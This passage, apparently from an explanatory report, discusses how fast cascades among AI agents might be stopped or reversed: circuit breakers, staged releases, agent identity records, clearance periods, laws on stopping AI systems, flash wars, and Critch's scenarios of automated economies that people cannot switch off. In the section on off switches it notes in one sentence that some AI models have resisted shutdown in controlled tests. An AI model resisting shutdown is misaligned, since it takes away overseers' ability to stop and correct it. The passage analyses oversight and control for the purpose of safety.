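Chen recommends setting a circuit breaker's threshold well outside a market's normal swings and looking for direct signs of disorder as well as falling prices. Designers of circuit breakers for AI agents could do the same. Reid and colleagues suggest measuring how much agents in a marketplace act in unison, then slowing or pausing them in stages. A gradual slowdown may also give agents less reason to hurry than a sudden stop at a known limit.

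### Noticing faults sooner

In a *staged release*, a company sends new software to a few users and waits before sending it to everyone else. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update of July 2024 to 1 per cent of the affected computers first, about 85,000 might have crashed instead of 8.5 million. However, a staged release makes every other computer wait longer for the update, which matters when the update blocks a new attack.

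Staged releases work well for faults that appear immediately in a single machine, but less well for faults that appear only when many agents are running. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, 200 agents that acted on false news usually caused a crash but 100 rarely did, so a trial with 100 would probably have looked safe.

Identifying agents and recording their actions can shorten the search for a fault's source. When Hugging Face cut off its attackers in July 2026, it did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face made it public. Reid and colleagues recommend that every agent in a shared marketplace carry an identity linked to a responsible person or company. Each company would keep a signed record of what its agents did, in a form that others could not secretly alter. The signature would show who vouched for the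 record, but the record could still be false.

These measures help most with honest mistakes, because an agent using stolen login details would appear under someone else's name. They also require competitors to share information about their business. Reid and colleagues note that large suppliers of agent software may adopt incompatible identity systems, and that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them.

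A register of which agents depend on one another would also help. *The CASE Framework* recommends keeping one and placing circuit breakers where the register shows that cascades could spread, rather than at the boundaries between a company's departments. Compiling a register within one company mostly takes effort, but the bakery cannot list connections it doesn't know about.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reviews proposals for automatic monitors, firewalls between agents and oversight shared among several organisations, and concludes that none is mature enough for confident real-world use.

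### Making harm reversible

Reversible transactions give people more time to respond without slowing the agents' decisions. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on computer equipment. During several days of negotiation, the owner realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and changes it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. With a *clearance period*, the owner could still cancel before the deal became final.

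Markets sometimes reverse trades. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that reached the public record after the March 2020 halts had begun, while CME cancelled none of the futures trades made in the same periods. Cancelling a trade can harm a party that has already acted on it, so a seller in a market with clearance periods has to wait for a deal to clear before shipping anything. A chain of four deals takes four days if each one depends on the one before and takes a day to clear.

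When an agent's action is immediately irreversible, nothing can give people more time to respond. Nagaraj and Lee argue that owners have to prevent the harm from such actions by removing the agent's ability to cause it. An agent without access to the only copy of a database cannot delete it, however capable later versions become, whereas a monitor has to improve as the agents do. Nagaraj and Lee also expect companies to spend too little on prevention, because part of the benefit goes to others whom a cascade would have reached. They regard this as a reason for regulation. Their model sets out the reasoning but doesn't estimate how large the shortfall would be.

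### What rules and standards require

Few laws require any of this for AI agents. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined 40 sets of AI rules and standards from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could start again.

The European Union's AI Act goes further than most by requiring systems it classes as high-risk to let a person interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state. Companies that use such a system must suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. The Act does not specify who else may order a suspension or what evidence would justify it. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August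 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that buys flour would probably not count as high-risk.

South Korea provides for the emergency shutdown of "intelligent information services", but only at the request of a government agency. A US executive order of June 2026 recognised the risks of AI agents but gave nobody the power to halt them. The AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress the following month but had not passed when Perez wrote in October. State laws mostly require companies to report or assess risks.

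Financial firms face older and stricter rules. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, and these rules cover AI agents that trade for these firms. FINRA's December 2025 warning about agents that act without approval was guidance and created no new duties.

Other official work mostly offers advice. Reid and colleagues' study, commissioned by the Australian government, sets out who could apply each safeguard but makes no policy recommendations. OWASP's guidance is voluntary.

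Perez had two language models from rival companies classify reports of harm from a public database of AI incidents. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 cases he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where somebody could have, they usually lacked the legal authority in cases of fraud, deepfakes and similar harms, and the technical means in cases involving agents and physical machines. The figures are approximate, because the two models may share errors, and some harm is complete before anybody could intervene.

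### No common off switch

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. When one organisation runs all the agents, it can stop them. When several organisations join a marketplace with agreed rules, the marketplace operator can suspend an agent there but can't stop what it does elsewhere. On the open internet, no one has authority over all the agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise concludes that detecting and limiting failures that grow across agents requires measures that "no single party can implement alone".

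The developer of a widely used model comes closest to having an off switch, because it can cut off every agent that runs on the model. Events in June 2026 show how blunt that would be. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July, almost three weeks later. If many businesses relied on agents running on one model for payments and deliveries, a similar shutdown would be a common-mode failure, and it would not stop agents running on other models.

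Perez compares AI agents with older machines that people have learned to stop. An escalator has a red button that anyone may press. A chemical plant has to shut down in a planned sequence, because an abrupt stop can cause the release that operators want to avoid. Stopping one train affects others on the line, so railways coordinate stops across the network. Agents in an ecosystem have both problems, since an abrupt stop can cause harm and stopping one agent affects others, but they lack a railway's central control. Some AI models have also resisted shutdown in controlled tests.

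An emergency stop button helps only if someone presses it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The button was marked, and nobody needed permission to use it. The employee who first notices strange orders from an AI agent will often have no marked stop button and need permission to stop the agent, and may also be afraid of stopping the company's business by mistake.

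Perez proposes several places to stop an agent instead of one switch. Companies would have to keep each of them working, and a public authority could order cloud providers and similar services to interrupt agents in an emergency. Regulators and independent evaluators would have a right to the evidence needed to decide. He would also require alternatives that do not depend on AI, for when a stop fails or comes too late. Because an authority could misuse this power, he treats stopping too much as a risk alongside stopping too little.

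Until such powers exist, owners can control only their own agents. Reid and colleagues advise companies whose agents deal with strangers on the open internet to assume that any stranger may be hostile, even one that seems cooperative at first.

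## Could a fast cascade among AI agents become a catastrophe?

A fast cascade among AI agents could become a catastrophe if it cut off several essential services at once and people could not restore them in time. No automated cascade has done this so far. The worst ones unfolded in seconds or minutes, and people repaired most of the damage within hours or days.

### What separates an accident from a catastrophe

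Whether a cascade is a catastrophe depends partly on how much harm it does. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts to rate AI risks on a five-level scale. The highest level, "catastrophic", covers harm such as more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion or several countries without power. The level below, "severe", covers up to a million deaths or $10 billion in losses.

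However, a cascade's peak size can be a misleading guide to whether it is a catastrophe. Spain and Portugal lost power together in April 2025, which matches one of these examples, but both had it back within 16 hours. A false tweet in 2013 briefly wiped $136 billion off US shares, but prices recovered within minutes. Both events were accidents rather than catastrophes because most of the harm was reversible.

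Whether people can reverse the harm depends largely on their reserves. They can get through a failure if

time to restore the service < time their reserves last.

Suppose a hospital has enough generator fuel for 72 hours. A 16-hour blackout uses less than a quarter of it, but a five-day blackout leaves the patients without power for two days. Saving the grid might require a response within 20 seconds, but the hospital has three days to protect its patients.

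A cascade that spreads across sectors can close the longer window too. Lorries bring more fuel in a blackout that affects nothing else, but if the cascade has also stopped payments, phones and traffic, the fuel may not arrive and repairs will take longer.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a local failure becomes a global catastrophe only if the harm spreads widely, people fail to stop it, and they then fail to recover. They argue that each step needs its own evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a serious fault each step has a one-in-ten chance of happening if the previous ones have. One fault in 1,000 would then end in catastrophe. But a fault that spreads widely might also disable the tools people need to respond. If that raised the chances of the last two steps to one in two each, one fault in 40 would end in catastrophe.

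Even then, humanity would probably survive. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and could adapt after a global disaster, so a claim that AI could cause extinction needs a separate argument.

### A cascade across sectors

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay that appeared on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website in November 2025, opens with a fictional cascade in July 2028:

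1. A minor bug disables a company that manages traffic for many large internet services.
2. The services' AI agents automatically rent servers from other cloud companies.
3. Agents at those companies mistake the rush for a cyberattack, lock out new customers and slow down existing ones.
4. Some businesses switch to their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and the power companies' agents impose blackouts.
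5. Self-driving cars lose their connections and pull over, which leaves ambulances stuck in traffic.
6. Millions of small investors' agents try to profit from the turmoil, and share prices swing wildly.

In the essay's scenario, hundreds of people die and markets lose trillions of dollars, though each agent does what its owner wanted, as in Perrow's system accidents. Some steps have precedents. The Amazon outage of 2025 spread to services that had little to do with one another, and automatic safeguards made it last longer. The scenario's jump in electricity demand is less convincing, because businesses that move work to their own servers reduce the load on the cloud companies' machines. The essay concedes that experts could quibble with the details.

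In this scenario, the cascade ends after days, when governments or exchanges have closed all markets and IT teams have restored some order. Its death toll would make it a severe accident on Saeri and colleagues' scale. Whether the financial loss was catastrophic would depend on how much of it markets regained. The cascade could have lasted weeks if the IT teams had relied on agents running in the clouds that had locked them out.

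### Flash wars

Harm in war is often irreversible from the start, since nobody can cancel a missile strike the way an exchange can cancel trades. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, fears a *flash war*, in which military systems react to each other so quickly that people struggle to control the escalation. He noted in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that share markets have. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he described the pressure on militaries to act faster to keep up.

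Suppose two countries' systems each answer an attack with one that is 1.5 times as strong. The tenth answer is about 58 times as strong as the first attack (1.5¹⁰). Diplomats have ten days to step in if each answer takes a day, but less than two minutes if each takes ten seconds.

If one of the countries requires a person to approve every answer, and each approval takes ten minutes, the ten answers take about 51 minutes. The attacks still grow just as strong unless that person chooses restraint or somebody uses the time to contact the other side. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania likewise argues that human involvement may only delay escalation unless something can halt it on all sides. Commanders under time pressure may also defer to the machine's judgement.

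Andrew Critch, a co-author of *ARCHES*, tells a similar story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and one system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack. The system retaliates automatically in one version, while people retaliate under public orders in the other. Everyone dies in both, because each country relies on the threat of total retaliation. Critch adds that a slow war gives people more chances to make peace, so a flash war might be more likely to end in extinction.

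The scenario with people in charge assumes that they act on a false warning without checking it. NORAD's staff checked theirs because they had independent evidence and enough time to use it. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a country usually gains little by deciding in seconds, unless it fears losing its weapons or leaders before it can respond.

A flash war is more plausible where weapons act faster than people can decide, as in cyberattacks or close-range drone combat. Such a clash could start a larger war, but the most destructive decisions would probably still take longer. AI could mislead people even if they had hours to make those decisions. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises the concern that defence planners might rely on AI recommendations that are unreliable and hard to explain.

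### Why past cascades were reversible

The best reason to doubt that a fast cascade would become a catastrophe is how past ones ended.

| Event | Length of the collapse or fault | Time to recover | Who was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Under 5 minutes for the worst part | About 15 minutes for most prices | Buyers willing to return, and staff to restart trading programs and cancel trades |
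| North American blackout, 2003 | About 7 minutes | Up to 4 days in parts of the United States | Crews to restart power stations and reconnect lines |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | 78 minutes | Hours or days | Staff to repair computers one at a time |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | 24 seconds | Almost 16 hours in Spain | Crews to restart power stations and reconnect lines |

Spain's grid collapsed in 24 seconds, and the recovery took about 2,400 times as long. Most of the harm in such a blackout accumulates while people are restoring power, so a two-minute collapse would have made little difference to customers. The speed mattered because it left no time to prevent the blackout.

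The table also shows how much the recoveries depended on people who could do the work without the failed system. In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell make this argument about the Flash Crash. People reversed the damage then, but Critch and Russell warn that this "might not always be possible" as AI becomes more powerful and widespread.

Their account gives people slightly too much credit, because prices began to recover just after an automatic five-second pause. But the pause could help only because enough traders still thought the shares were worth buying. If most investors had handed their decisions to similar agents that had all read the same false news, fewer buyers might have returned.

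### Will companies adopt agents slowly enough?

A fault can spread only as far as agents have the power to act. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that companies adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as the risk that they will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand trials only as far as safety allowed.

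Narayanan and Kapoor also expect careless companies to lose money. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo had a strong safety culture and led the market, while Uber had a notoriously lax one and sold its self-driving unit. Where careless companies don't lose money, Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to step in, as regulators did with new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash.

One of their own examples shows the limits of this caution. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases. The failure gives hospitals good reason to be careful with future tools, but it was discovered only after the tool was in use.

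Slow average adoption also protects people less if the best-connected companies adopt agents first. In the earlier example of 100 agents, the ten busiest had 320 of the 500 link ends. If all 100 were companies and only those ten used unsupervised agents, adoption would be 10 per cent, but the ten would have 64 per cent of the link ends. Payment firms and cloud providers are well connected in this way, and they have strong reasons to automate.

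Even gradual adoption can cause a sudden change in risk. Suppose a fault passes only between unsupervised agents, and R would be 5 if every company used one. If companies adopt these agents at random, R is 5 times the share of companies using them. Below 20 per cent, every cascade stays small. At 25 per cent, R is 1.25, and by the earlier equation a large cascade reaches about 37 per cent of the agents. At 40 per cent, it reaches about 80 per cent. Regulators would have time to respond only if they were measuring adoption as it grew.

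Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the rate of adoption is important to watch. In 2025, they had seen no rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks. Robinhood's agent-run accounts and Amazon's use of an agent on live systems weaken that claim but do not refute it, because nobody knows how much those accounts trade, and Amazon now requires a second person's approval.

The two authors also allow for exceptions, such as a company so large that its failure would do great harm before the market could punish it. Their example is an agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument for slow adoption does not address fears of a flash war.

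Their main recommendation is *resilience*, the capacity to deal with harm when it occurs. It includes early warning systems, stronger defences for infrastructure and enough competition to keep many services from depending on one model. Companies have begun some of this work. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic limits how many agents can run at once in a session and how far they can delegate work to further agents.

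The history of market halts suggests that resilience improves slowly and partly through failure. The turmoil of August 2015, for example, exposed problems in the rules written after the Flash Crash. Investors could learn this way because each fall was mostly reversible. People would have fewer chances to learn from failures that permanently destroyed data or caused many deaths.

### When dependence grows for years

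People may lose the ability to recover from a failure long before one happens. A company that relies on agents can save money by cutting its reserves and by not replacing staff who know how to work without agents when they leave. Each cut seems safe because the agents are working well.

Suppose a payment company's staff could restore its service by hand in 12 hours, and its customers have enough cash for 72. Every year the company loses 15 per cent of the staff with this skill, and the customers keep 10 per cent less cash. If the work divides evenly among the staff, restoring the service after t years takes 12 / 0.85ᵗ hours, while the cash lasts 72 × 0.9ᵗ hours. The two are equal when

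t = ln(72 / 12) / −ln(0.85 × 0.9) ≈ 6.7 years.

After six years, the staff would need 32 hours and the cash would last 38. A year later, they would need 37 hours and the cash would last 34. The company's daily service could look perfect throughout, or even improve. A cascade that customers could easily have survived in the first year would leave them without money in the seventh, even though it spread no faster.

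Critch thinks tight coupling also tends to grow, because people often fix the problems it causes by coupling the system even more tightly. For example, if a company's agents make mistakes too fast for staff to check, the company might add another agent to check their work. The new agent may catch many errors, but the company then depends on it as well as the original agents.

In Critch's story of a "flash economy", this dependence grows within two years. A company releases free software that bargains on its own, and developers use it to build trading organisations that need no staff. Five of these organisations exist after a month, and within five months they have deals with almost every major company. By the end of the first year they are building 100,000 free houses a day. Governments hesitate to act because people are benefiting.

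In the second year, automated factories start building more factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and then produces five more a day, so one could become more than a million in eight days (6⁸ ≈ 1.7 million) if materials lasted. This is the least believable step, since real factories take months or years to build. But by this point in the scenario, people already depend on the organisations and cannot stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen eventually run out.

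The cause in this story is competition, which favours companies that hand over more decisions to their agents. It is not a cascade, because no fault passes from agent to agent. Critch argues that switching off any one agent or company would not stop the process. The story explains less well why the owners do nothing. If they still controlled their agents, they would surely use them to protect food and water. They must either have lost that control or fear that a company that slowed down alone would fail.

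Critch and Russell describe a slower version in which people could still shut down the automated companies, but depend on them so heavily that doing so would cause decades of hardship and perhaps famine. They compare people to ants that feed only on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees.

This outcome is not inevitable. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who hand decisions to AI may keep both the right to take them back and alternatives to fall back on. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to help, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They also think more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI.

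These forces should work well against errors that customers notice every week. They work less well against lost reserves, because a company without reserves looks more efficient than its rivals until a rare failure comes. People who only supervise work can also lose the skill to do it, as Bainbridge found with plant operators. A bank could keep the skill by having its staff run payments by hand for a day each year. This would also show how long a recovery would take, but it would cost money that a competitor might save.

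### What experts estimate

There seems to be no published estimate of the chance that a fast cascade among AI agents will cause a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers threats from algorithmic bias to catastrophic loss of control, according to Saeri and colleagues. Its more than 90 contributors include Russell as well as Narayanan and Kapoor, so the inclusion of a threat does not mean that they all consider it likely.

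Saeri and colleagues' own survey comes closest to an estimate. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts judged 24 risks, each rating only those within their expertise. One risk, "multi-agent risks", covers conflict, collusion and new security weaknesses as well as cascading failures. The experts estimated each risk's chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. The estimates were above 5 per cent for all 24 risks and above 10 per cent for five. Multi-agent risks were not among those five, so the estimate for them lies between about 5 and 10 per cent.

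That range is probably too high for a fast cascade alone, which is only one part of the category. Some experts may also have counted large but temporary failures, since the scale uses several countries without power as an example of catastrophe. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than their peers, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. They add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

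Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures for the 24 risks as if the risks were independent, because the catastrophes probably overlap. Under that assumption, a 5 per cent chance for each would mean a 71 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 (1 − 0.95²⁴).

Narayanan and Kapoor reject such probabilities altogether, because there is no set of similar past events to calculate them from. This objection is only partly right for cascades. Blackouts, market crashes and software outages provide some evidence of how often a fault spreads and how long repairs take, but almost none about whether people could recover if agents ran payments, power and transport and all three failed together.
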